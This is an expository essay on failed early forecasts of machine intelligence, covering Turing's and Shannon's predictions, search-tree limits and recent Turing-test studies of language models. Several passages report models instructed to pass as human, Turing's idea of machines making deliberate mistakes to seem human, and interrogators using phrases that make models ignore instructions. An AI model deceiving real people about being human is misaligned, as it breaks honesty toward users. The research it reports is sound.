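# Early predictions of machine intelligence that failed, and the technical limits behind the failures

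## The first computers, the first programs and what a technical ceiling is

From about 1950, mathematicians, engineers and psychologists who worked with the first electronic computers began to forecast what such machines would soon do. They included Alan Turing, Claude Shannon, Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. Over the next three decades, forecasters predicted that computers would hold a conversation, beat the world chess champion, translate between languages, interpret camera images and, in the boldest forecasts, do any intellectual work that a person can do. Many of them gave dates, and many of those dates passed without the predicted result. John McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester named the field "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, which met at Dartmouth College in 1956.

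Most of these forecasters knew the machines well, and some had written the first programs that did anything clever. When their predictions failed, it was usually because of how the programs worked and because of obstacles that a bigger machine would not have removed.

### Memory and speed, 1950 to 1960

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a digital computer as having three parts. The store holds numbers and instructions. The executive unit carries out single operations, such as an addition, and the control makes sure the machine follows its instructions in the right order.

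Turing had access to such a machine. Manchester appointed him in September 1948, and by the autumn of 1949 engineers there had the Manchester Mark 1 fully working, according to the University of Manchester's *The Manchester Mark 1*. Turing itemised its store: 64 magnetic tracks with 2,560 binary digits (bits) each, eight electronic tubes with 1,280 each, and about 300 other bits, for a total of 174,380. That is about 22 kilobytes, or some ten pages of typing. In practice, no more than 47 tracks ever worked at one time, enough for about 3,000 numbers. An instruction took about 1.8 thousandths of a second, according to the University of Manchester's *The Ferranti Mark 1*, so the computer carried out roughly 550 a second. Its commercial successor, the Ferranti Mark 1 of 1951, cut the time to 1.2 thousandths, but programming it was tedious. Each instruction was written as four characters from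 a set of 32 teleprinter characters, whose order programmers had to memorise.

Computers had advanced considerably by the middle of the decade. IBM's *704 electronic data-processing machine* (1955), the manual for a large scientific computer, gives a speed of about 40,000 instructions a second and a main memory of 4,096, 8,192 or 32,768 words of 36 bits, the largest being about 147 kilobytes. Whatever did not fit was stored on magnetic drums or tape, and the program had to copy it back into main memory before using it. A tape held up to 900,000 words, and a full one took at least six minutes to read.

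The American chip maker NVIDIA lists a single Rubin chip, a present-day machine, at 130 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Its figures for an installation of 40,000 such chips work out to about 300 gigabytes of memory per chip.

| Machine | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester Mark 1 (1949) | about 550 | about 22 kilobytes, magnetic tracks included |
| IBM 704 (1955) | about 40,000 | up to about 147 kilobytes of main memory |
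| One NVIDIA Rubin chip (2026) | about 130 trillion | about 300 gigabytes |

The Rubin chip is about three billion times as fast as the 704 and has about two million times as much memory. The speed ratio is rough because IBM counted all kinds of instructions on typical problems, while NVIDIA counts only arithmetic.

### Programs, trees and rules of thumb

A program is a list of instructions in the computer's store. Turing's own specimens make a program of two lines:

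1. Add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302, and leave the sum in 4302.
2. If position 4605 holds 0, jump to the instruction in position 6707; if not, go on to the next one.

Inside the machine, the first line might be stored as the ten digits 6809430217, where the final 17 means "add". The second line is a jump, which lets a program repeat the same instructions until some condition holds, so a short list can do a long job. Turing compared this to a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning and pins up one notice in the hall instead of asking him afresh each day. Much of the later trouble began with the method he gave for making a machine do what a person does, which was to ask the person how it is done and translate the answer into instructions.

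Many problems that seem to call for intelligence are problems of choice. A program can represent the choices as a search tree, whose branches show every possible sequence of choices from a starting point. With b choices at each of d steps, the tree has b^d end points. Two choices at each of three steps give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 end points, and ten choices at each of six steps give a million.

Arthur Samuel of IBM faced such a tree when he wrote a program to play checkers (draughts) in the 1950s. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in the business magazine Fortune, describes how the program looked ahead through its own moves, the opponent's replies and the counter-replies. A whole game offered about 10^40 choices, far too many to run through. Shannon had published a much larger number for chess.

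So Samuel, like nearly everyone else in the field, relied on heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens a search but may miss the best answer. In checkers, one might be to look first at moves that capture a piece, and to drop any line of play that loses two pieces for nothing. This saves a lot of time but will occasionally discard a brilliant sacrifice.

Samuel also had the program learn. One routine stored past positions together with how they had turned out, and another adjusted the way the program scored a position. The program ended up beating him consistently. In the simplest form of learning from examples, a machine can learn to name letters without anyone writing a rule for what an A looks like. The machine is shown a picture of a letter and names it. If the name is wrong, the machine's internal numbers are shifted slightly towards the right answer. The process then repeats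 with the next picture.

Burck found researchers following two broad approaches in 1964. Some built neural networks, systems of simple connected units whose connection strengths come from training on examples. Others analysed a problem themselves and wrote explicit symbols and rules for it, an approach now known as symbolic AI. Burck judged that the second approach had been more productive so far.

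### Combinatorial explosion

If a problem has 10 choices at each step, a machine that can examine a million end points in the time available can search six steps ahead, because 10^6 is a million. A machine 1,000 times faster can examine a billion end points, or 10^9, and search nine steps ahead, a gain of only three. In general, a machine k times faster can search log k / log b steps further, where b is the number of choices at each step. With 30 choices, a machine 1,000 times faster gains only about two steps.

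This is combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows so fast that faster machines help little. If checking one end point took a single operation, though in practice it takes more, the IBM 704 could search the ten-way tree to a depth of eight steps in an hour. A Rubin chip could reach 17 steps in the same time, a gain of nine steps from seventy years of engineering. The 10^40 operations for checkers would take the Rubin chip more than a hundred million times the age of the universe.

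The same arithmetic makes small demonstrations misleading. Three steps of the ten-way tree have 1,000 end points, which even the Manchester Mark 1 could have checked in about two seconds. Twelve steps have a trillion, which would have taken the 704 more than nine months. Solving the three-step version in front of visitors is therefore no evidence that a program can solve the twelve-step version, even though both might be called the same problem.

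Heuristics help because they reduce b, which a faster machine does not do. If a rule of thumb keeps only the best-looking three of the ten choices, twelve steps have 3^12 = 531,441 end points, and the search takes the 704 about 13 seconds instead of nine months. But the rule may discard the right choice. If it keeps the right choice nine times in ten, independently at each step, the complete right sequence of twelve survives only about 28 per cent of the time. The success of a heuristic search depends very largely on how good the rule is, and good rules were much harder to find than fast machines.

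### What a technical ceiling is

A technical ceiling is a limit on what a method can do that more work of the same kind does not overcome. A different method may overcome it, or far more computing power or data. Four kinds of ceiling matter for the early forecasts, and they have different solutions.

The simplest technical ceiling is too little computing power, where the method is sound but the machine is too small or too slow for it. Time and money raise this kind of ceiling. For example, a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 dots, with one byte for each dot, takes up a million bytes. That is nearly seven times the main memory of the largest IBM 704, not counting the memory needed for a program to find objects in the picture.

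Growth in the number of possibilities can look like a lack of computing speed, because it also makes the program take too long. But a faster machine lets the program search only two or three steps further. To do better, the program needs a way to avoid searching most of the tree.

A third obstacle is a method that cannot represent the answer. A program that sorts sentences by counting how often each word appears has to treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. A faster computer or more sentences to learn from would not change that. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mentions a famous example, the proofs Minsky and Seymour Papert published in 1969 of what simple neural networks could not do.

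Finally, the method may be able to hold the answer, but nobody has supplied the knowledge or data it needs. Turing's recipe, which was to ask the person how the task is done, fails when the person cannot say. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT, whom Burck quotes, thought this was normal in pattern recognition, where very often the basis of a man's classification "is unknown even to himself". Few people could write down how they tell a hurried 4 from a hurried 9. A machine can get around this by learning from examples, if someone has collected them and the machine has room for them. The whole store of the Manchester Mark 1 would have held about 435 pictures of digits at 20 by 20 black-or-white dots, with no space left for the program.

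In practice the four ceilings overlap, so deciding which one stopped a given project is partly a matter of judgement. For example, a checkers program that could score every position perfectly would need to look only one move ahead, so a shortage of computing power for the search is also, in a sense, a shortage of knowledge about checkers.

When one method reaches its ceiling, a different program on the same computer may still succeed. The main reason, given in Turing's paper, is that digital computers are universal. With enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program, a digital computer can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states. Universality does not guarantee that a good program for conversation or translation exists, let alone that anyone will find it soon. But it does mean that some critics of early AI were wrong to conclude from the failure of one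 method that computers could not do the task.

People in the field knew the difference between what was possible in principle and what was possible in fact. In a passage that Burck reprints, John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Selfridge compared AI researchers to pioneers at the edge of a new continent who had tested their axes on twigs. Some trees might be miles thick, and some rivers might be too fast to bridge in fact, even if they could be bridged in principle. But the pioneers saw no "river of molten lava", an obstacle that would make them admit that their tools were the wrong ones. This was a fair account of what researchers had seen so far, but they had tried only small problems and so had seen little of what lay ahead.

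### How to judge a forecast

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) define a prediction as any statement about future AI that events could show to be false. A prediction therefore needs no date, and a claim that something is impossible also counts. The researchers advise looking for the most reasonable testable version of a claim, and warn against exaggerating opponents' claims or toning down those of allies.

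Judging a forecast starts with its original wording. Muehlhauser traced many early forecasts to their sources and concluded that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best known. Minsky denied making one of the most quoted, which Life magazine attributed to him in 1970. The next things to establish are the date the forecast fell due, if it had one, and what would have counted as fulfilment. The standard for fulfilment has to come from the text and its context, because it is easy to redefine success once one knows what machines went on to do. It also matters whether the forecast came true late. Someone who was thirty years out misjudged the difficulty but was right that a machine could do the task, which is a different mistake from expecting something that never happens.

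A remark Minsky made in 1964 shows how much these points can matter. He told the journalist Burck, who quoted him directly, that in ten years "we may have something with which we can carry on a reasonable conversation". With hard work it might take five, he said, and if researchers loafed it might never come. Every part of the statement has a "may" in it, so strictly speaking no outcome could have contradicted it. To check it, we have to read "may" as "probably will", which makes the deadline 1974. The result also depends on what the conversation was to be about, which Minsky did not say. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could converse about toy blocks on a table by the early 1970s, which was on time if that subject is enough. Machines that could talk about whatever a person might bring up arrived almost half a century late.

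## Turing's forecast for the year 2000

Turing's 1950 forecast about machine conversation was much more exact than Minsky's. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he replaced it with a game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

In Turing's imitation game, which most people now call the Turing test, an interrogator questions a man and a woman by teleprinter, without seeing them, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and might claim that his hair is nine inches long. The woman does best by telling the truth. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, and the interrogator has to tell him from the machine.

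Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer to play the imitation game so well that an ordinary interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, would correctly identify the machine at most 70 per cent of the time. The computer would need a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes).

An interrogator guessing at random would be right half the time. Turing's forecast allowed interrogators to be right 70 per cent of the time, so he was predicting a fairly good imitation. He set a higher standard for the game itself, in which the machine had to deceive the interrogator as often as the man did.

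Writers have often confused the forecast with the test's criterion. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, complains in his notes to Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* and two BBC broadcasts that people misquote the forecast as a promise of artificial intelligence indistinguishable from human intelligence by 2000. Some have even reversed the figure, saying that the computer would fool the interrogator 70 per cent of the time. Armstrong and colleagues correctly give the forecast as a 30 per cent pass rate on their first page, but two pages later they give it as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000". *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular people, carefully distinguishes the 70 per cent figure from the test's criterion.

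Near the end of the paper, Turing expressed the hope that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but he gave no date. His only other forecast for the end of the century was that one would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. That is hard to check, though people who speak this way today can still expect objections.

Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his forecast, and said the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. According to his friend and fellow logician Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes in introducing Turing's paper, Turing meant the paper as "propaganda" to make philosophers and scientists take the idea of intelligent machines seriously.

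### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing based the figure of 10^9 binary digits on a guess about the brain. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 digits. He favoured the lower estimates and supposed that most of the capacity held visual impressions, so he would be surprised if the game took more than 10^9 digits, at least against a blind man. He put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at 2 × 10^9. Engineers could already build a store of 10^7. Turing thought the machine probably did not need to be any faster, because its parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells.

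That left the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might do the job:

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 = 1,095,000,000

This calculation doesn't allow for Sundays and holidays. With 300 working days a year, the total is 900 million, which is close enough. If Turing meant binary digits, as the total requires, a thousand a day is 50 instructions for the Ferranti Mark 1, because each instruction took 20 digits (four characters of five digits each).

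Turing's estimate that about sixty programmers could write the program in fifty years assumed that none of their work would be thrown away. It also made a larger assumption, that they would know what to write. An invented dialogue in the same paper gives an idea of how much knowledge the program would need. An interrogator asks a witness who has written a sonnet whether "a winter's day" would do in place of "a summer's day". The witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick, who reminds people of Christmas, would not mind the comparison. The witness answers that people mean a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. A program that could keep this up would need to know about weather, Dickens and flattery, and to work out which was relevant to each reply. Nobody had a list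 of such common-sense knowledge, and the next question might require knowledge of something else.

Turing wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" than programming an adult mind, and he proposed programming a child's mind and educating it. He pictured a child's brain as a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. Turing thought programmers could write the mechanism because there was so little of it, and teaching would fill the sheets. The experimenter would try to teach one machine, then alter it and see whether the next one learned better. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

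The teaching would begin with rewards and punishments. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. Turing saw that this could be only part of the method, because a pupil with no other channel receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", and who would be hit many times before finishing. If each signal carries one binary digit, filling a store of 10^9 digits takes a billion signals, or nearly 32 years at one a second, day and night.

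Turing also wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine orders in a symbolic language. If the machine had stored as established facts that the teacher had said "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true, it could combine them into an order to itself and start on the homework. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

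### The talks of 1951 and 1952

Turing returned to the subject in two talks in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* he wanted a schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of the machine's workings to teach it, using two keys that stood for pleasure and pain. He also made predictions that went well beyond conversation, saying that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He gave no dates for these predictions.

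Turing also made a forecast in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He thought it would probably be possible by the end of the century to program a machine so that it was "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or the machine was answering typed questions. He mentioned no percentage or time limit, and taken literally, this forecast is bolder than his 1950 one. Yet he also told listeners that nobody knew how to write the program. He compared the task to writing a book about family life on Mars while on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to put on it. He said the computer would have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. He also thought that machines more intelligent than people, if they came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

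In January 1952 Turing took part in a BBC discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. He described a revised version of his test, in which a jury would question a series of hidden players, some of them human. The jurors should not be experts on machines, and the machine would pass if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of them. Newman said such a match would be a long time off, "if the machine is to stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing agreed, saying, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

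The published text comes from a script with a note saying that nobody had checked it against the broadcast. King's College, Cambridge, has two undated copies of the typescript, according to the Turing Archive's *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, and no recording survives. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who studied the scripts for IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, found that all four speakers changed their lines before airtime, Turing more than anyone, and that the BBC has kept the final version. She also reports that Turing said "at least 100 years" on air. The four were reading prepared remarks, so the figure was not a slip of the tongue.

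Copeland reconciles Turing's fifty-year and hundred-year forecasts by taking the second, from 1952, to concern a more substantial success. On his reading, Turing expected a machine to fool three in ten interrogators over five minutes by about 2000, but none to do as well as the man in the original game before 2052. This is plausible, but the phrase "no questions barred" does not explain the difference on its own, because the 1950 game already allowed questions on almost any subject. Turing's talk of May 1951 is even harder to reconcile with this reading. He may have grown more cautious over the next eight months, or he may have thought Newman meant a much harsher examination.

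In the discussion, Newman also raised time as an obstacle. A method that needs thousands of millions of years is useless, and he thought it most unlikely that engineers would ever provide more than "a thousand or two times our present speeds". The Rubin chip is about 150 billion times as fast as the Ferranti Mark 1, so this was a far worse forecast than any of Turing's. Turing had written in 1950 that more speed was probably unnecessary, but he now told Newman that all the real technical difficulty lay in time. He was reassured that brains overcome this difficulty.

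Jefferson doubted that any amount of speed or storage would help. In a 1949 lecture he had refused to call a machine the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing had told The Times that research at Manchester would investigate how far the machine could think for itself, which was more than Newman would have claimed, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. On the radio Jefferson estimated that matching the brain's cells would take 20,000 or more of Turing's machines, and that the result would still be too logical and have no hunger, fatigue or worries about tax. He also recalled that people since Descartes had been promising an artificial man within a few years, "perhaps 3 or 4 or maybe 50". Turing replied that size was what mattered, meaning how much information the machine could store.

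### From the Loebner Prize to GPT-4.5

Turing forecast that by 2000 judges would mistake a machine for a human three times in ten. Hugh Loebner, a New York businessman, started a regular contest in 1991, offering $100,000 for the first program to pass the Turing test and $2,000 a year for the best attempt. At the January 2000 contest at Dartmouth College, the judges never mistook a computer for a human, though they mistook humans for computers ten times.

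The judges at Dartmouth met one player at a time. Copeland thinks this is unfair to the machine, because people who are determined not to be fooled will call anything doubtful a computer. He found the same pattern in tests of Parry, a program by Kenneth Colby that simulated a paranoid patient. Five of ten verdicts were wrong, and in four of those five, a person was mistaken for the program. In Turing's 1950 version, the interrogator compares two players, so the machine wins if the interrogator calls the human a machine. The Dartmouth contest therefore differed somewhat from the experiment Turing intended, but a score of zero doesn't support his forecast.

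In 2014 news media reported that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. Proudfoot accepts this trick as fair, since Turing allowed the machine all sorts of tricks, but she denies that the program passed. One problem with such claims is the pass mark of 30 per cent. A program that deceived that share of its judges in 2014 would have reached the level Turing forecast for 2000 without doing as well as a person.

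Large language models, neural networks that learn to produce language from enormous amounts of text, did much better. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test in which OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best set of instructions, passed in 49.7 per cent of games. Its predecessor GPT-3.5 passed in 20 per cent, and human players convinced their questioners in 66 per cent. *Who are you?* also cites a much larger trial, in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They recognised the bots only 60 per cent of the time, though they had less than half of Turing's five minutes.

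Two years later, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported an experiment with a design close to Turing's own. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then said which was human. The 126 psychology students and 158 paid participants from the recruitment site Prolific played 1,023 usable games. Two of the four systems served as comparisons: GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that answers by fixed rules. In some games, the researchers told the two newer models only to convince the interrogator that they were human. In others, the researchers also gave the models the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

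| Machine | Chosen as the human by students | By Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Turing's forecast corresponds to 30 per cent in this table. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person nearly three times in four. Without the persona its score was half that, so some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the persona instructions. They chose this version after trying five on seven models.

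Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention. They were, since they identified it as a machine in about three-quarters of the games. But ELIZA passed as human in the other quarter, which makes Turing's 30 per cent look like a low threshold. Among the Prolific participants, the program, almost sixty years old, came within three percentage points of that threshold.

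Most interrogators made small talk. Only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. The interrogators who did best said something bizarre to see how the player would react, or tried phrases known to make language models ignore their instructions. A player's ignorance was also a good sign that it was human. Turing had expected something like this, and wrote that a machine playing the game would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic. In his specimen dialogue, the player takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too small.

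Independent tests have had more varied results. Jones and Bergen cite three-party games in which interrogators spotted older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests AI systems as judges and is not a replication. Its 557 pairs of conversations come from a 284-person experiment by Jones, with the same number of participants and the same format as the Jones and Bergen study.

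Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, replicated Turing's imitation game in Finnish. They expected the machine to fail because Finnish has far less text to learn from than English and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. To prevent their own skill from affecting the result, they had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions from the description given to the players. Thirty-six people took part in May 2026. They could ask anything, with no time limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. In the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which is no better than guessing. Many were wrong because they took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human writer.

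With only 36 games, the published average and spread are compatible with judges being right up to about 68 per cent of the time. A larger trial might still find that Finns can tell the difference, but even 68 per cent is within Turing's limit.

People can still detect machines in some conversations. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. It is also harder for machines to pass as human in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were right about 73 per cent of the time, though Turing had excluded voices by insisting on typed answers. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) criticises the classical test for covering only a narrow part of natural conversation. That is a fair objection to using the test to measure intelligence, but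 it does not affect whether the forecast came true, because Turing had specified exactly which part he meant.

On this evidence, Turing's 1950 forecast came true about 23 years late, around 2023. His 1952 forecast, that success would take at least 100 years, seems to have been too cautious. After 74 years, the machine could pass as human with ordinary judges in Finland, who asked whatever they liked for as long as they liked.

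### How large the machine had to be

By 2000, anyone could buy a desktop computer with 128 megabytes of main memory, slightly more than Turing had thought necessary, but nobody had a program that could hold the kind of conversation he predicted. The knowledge that people use in conversation was too extensive and too poorly understood for anyone to write down, so the hand-written programs in the contests relied on evasions and stock replies, and more programmers would only have added more stock replies. Overcoming this limit required programs that learned from text people had already written, and that took a much bigger machine than Turing had imagined.

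LLaMa-3.1-405B, the only downloadable model that passed in the 2025 study, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, or 810 gigabytes, which is 6,500 times Turing's estimate of 10^9 bits. Compressing each parameter to four bits, which lowers quality somewhat, still leaves the model 1,600 times larger than he estimated. A smaller model might also pass, so this may not be the minimum size needed. The model's size falls within the range of 10^10 to 10^15 bits that Turing quoted for the brain. He erred by favoring the low end of that range and assuming that conversation needed only a small part of that capacity.

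Turing was more wrong about speed. A model of this kind does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 810 billion operations, to produce each word or piece of a word. At 550 operations a second, the Manchester Mark 1 would have needed 47 years for each one, even with unlimited storage.

Turing's argument for teaching the machine instead of programming it has held up much better. Language models get most of what they know from training, and rewards and punishments are only part of that process, as he said they would have to be. The second channel he wanted, alongside rewards and punishments, turned out to be ordinary writing rather than a special symbolic language. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, which is true of the people who train these models.

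In the 1952 discussion, Turing admitted that his own child machine had learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. He hoped for a snowball effect, in which a machine that had learned some things would pick up others without being taught them. Something similar happened with language models, but only after training on many times more text than a person could read in a lifetime. He had assumed that educating a machine would take about as much work as educating a child, which was a large underestimate.

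## What Claude Shannon forecast and what he doubted

Claude Shannon was a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories until he moved to MIT in 1956. In 1948 he published the theory that lets engineers measure information in bits and send it accurately over a noisy line. He wrote less about thinking machines than Turing did and seldom gave dates for his predictions. The best-known forecast credited to him, a robot like those of science fiction within "10 or 15 years", comes from a television film, and MIT's transcript of the film does not name the speaker.

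Shannon's earliest forecasts are in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), which he dated October 1948, two years before Turing published the imitation game. He thought chess was a good place to start because its rules and goal are exact, its discrete moves suit a digital computer, and the game is neither trivial nor too hard. He also argued that because people generally believed good chess takes thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

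### Why a machine cannot play perfect chess

In principle, a machine could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. Shannon calculated how long that would take. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one reply by Black give 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, which he rounded to 10^3. A typical game lasts about 40 moves on each side. The search tree therefore has this many end points:

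(10^3)^40 = 10^120

Rounding 900 up to 1,000 makes the total nearly 70 times larger. Shannon still considered the figure conservative, because the 40 moves only cover play until one player resigns, and the machine would have to calculate all the way to checkmate.

A machine that took a microsecond over each line of play would get through a million a second, or about 3 × 10^13 a year:

10^120 ÷ (3 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^106 years

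Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", which is correct but far too modest.

He also considered a dictionary that listed the right move for every position. To estimate its size, he counted the ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares, treating identical pieces as interchangeable:

64! ÷ (32! × (8!)^2 × (2!)^6) ≈ 10^43

There are far fewer possible chess positions than the estimated 10^120 possible games, because many games pass through the same position, but there are still far too many positions for any computer to store.

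Some games can be played perfectly without a full search or a dictionary of positions. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a simple formula shows whether a position is won or lost, and engineers had already built a machine that played it perfectly. Shannon thought people would probably never find a simple, exact formula for chess, and nobody has.

The figure of 10^120 rules out perfect play by exhaustive search, but not good play. Shannon cited Edgar Allan Poe's essay on Maelzel's Chess Automaton, a supposed machine with a chess master hidden inside, as a famous case of confusing the two. Poe argued that a man must be operating the automaton, since it sometimes lost. His conclusion was correct, but he wrongly assumed that a machine that always won would be as easy to design as one that won occasionally.

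### Type A and type B

Shannon set himself a more modest goal, a program that played "a tolerably good game". It needed an approximate way to score a position, and he offered this formula as an illustration:

score = White's points − Black's points

A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king is worth 200, so checkmate outweighs everything else. Each side also gains a tenth of a point for every legal move and loses half a point for every doubled, backward or isolated pawn. If White is a rook ahead, Black is a knight ahead and White has ten more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 in White's favour.

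The program then looks ahead, assuming that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. Shannon drew a small example in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first of the three moves. A program that examines every possible move this way, down to a fixed depth, follows what Shannon called a type A strategy.

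Shannon expected a chess program that examined every line of play to a fixed depth to be slow and weak. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking three moves ahead for each side gives 30^6, or roughly 10^9, final positions to score. At a microsecond per position, which he called very optimistic, choosing one move would take more than 16 minutes. Even if the Manchester Mark 1 could have scored a position in a single instruction, it would have taken three weeks. Memory was much less of a problem. Shannon estimated that the positions, lists of moves and scores would take up about 3,000 bits, less than 2 per cent of the Mark 1's store, though the program itself also needed space.

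The weakness came partly from stopping every line at the same depth. If a line ends with White's queen taking Black's queen, the formula puts White nine points ahead, even though Black is about to recapture. The program also spends most of its time examining moves that no sensible player would consider.

Shannon's type B strategy dealt with both faults. The program would follow a line of play until one function found the position settled, with no captures pending, going at least two moves deep and at most about ten. A second function would judge whether a move was worth exploring, favouring checks, captures and attacks and becoming stricter as the program went deeper.

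Shannon had evidence that people examine only selected moves. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and one of them considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions. Selection also lets a program look further ahead. With a billion end points, it can look three moves ahead on each side if it considers all 30 moves at each turn, and more than nine if it keeps only three. But Shannon warned that the selection must not discard moves that merely look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent seems able to take it, because these are often very strong.

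Programmers favoured type B until the 1970s, when type A programs became stronger, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*. Computers had become faster, and it was hard to write type B rules that dropped poor moves without dropping good ones, as Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy* explains. Programmers had also found a safe way to skip much of the tree, called alpha-beta search. In Shannon's small example, a program first finds that the first move is worth +1. If the first reply it tries against the second move scores −7, it can ignore the other replies, because Black will never let White do better than −7 there. With moves in the best possible order, this cuts a search of 30^6 end points (729 million) to about 54,000 and gives the same answer.

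Shannon favored the selective type B method, which proved less successful than type A, though modern programs add some selection to a mostly type A search. He did not exaggerate what type B could do. He believed that such a program would play "a fairly strong game" at about human speed, and that it might well beat its own designer if both had the same time to think. He gave no date and did not mention the world championship, and programs eventually played far better than he had forecast.

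Shannon also saw a limit that had little to do with speed. A chess master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, and a person can usually apply the general principle of one after seeing an example or two. A computer needed an exact description of each situation, including all the special cases, which chess books lacked because they were written for people. The same shortage of written-down knowledge later held back conversation programs.

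Shannon thought the main weakness of his chess program was that it would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested a second program that would adjust the numbers in the scoring formula based on which games the machine had won, but said that no method anyone had thought of so far seemed very practical. Samuel's checkers program did something very similar within a few years, so Shannon was too cautious in this case.

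### Eight other machines

Shannon hoped that work on chess would help with more important problems, and he listed eight other machines that might come of it:

1. A machine that designs electrical filters.
2. A machine that designs relay and switching circuits.
3. A machine that routes telephone calls according to the circumstances of each call.
4. A machine that does symbolic mathematics.
5. A machine that translates from one language to another.
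6. A machine that makes strategic decisions in simplified military operations.
7. A machine that orchestrates a melody.
8. A machine that carries out logical deduction.

Shannon believed that all eight machines were "possible developments in the immediate future", and that several were worth considering on economic grounds. He was claiming that engineers could build them, which is weaker than predicting that they would. The claim is still quite strong, because "immediate future" can hardly mean more than about ten years.

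Machines soon met Shannon's forecast for logical deduction, at least on a small scale. *Computers and Automata* (Shannon, 1953) describes a machine by McCallum and Smith that solved logic problems with up to seven statements, each either true or false. It could search all 2^7 = 128 combinations, but a problem with 40 statements would have had about a trillion, another case of combinatorial explosion. The machine could also take a shortcut by switching only the statements that appeared in unsatisfied conditions between true and false. This usually found an answer sooner, but the machine could get stuck repeating the same combinations. Shannon and his colleague Edward Moore also published a machine aid for circuit design in 1953.

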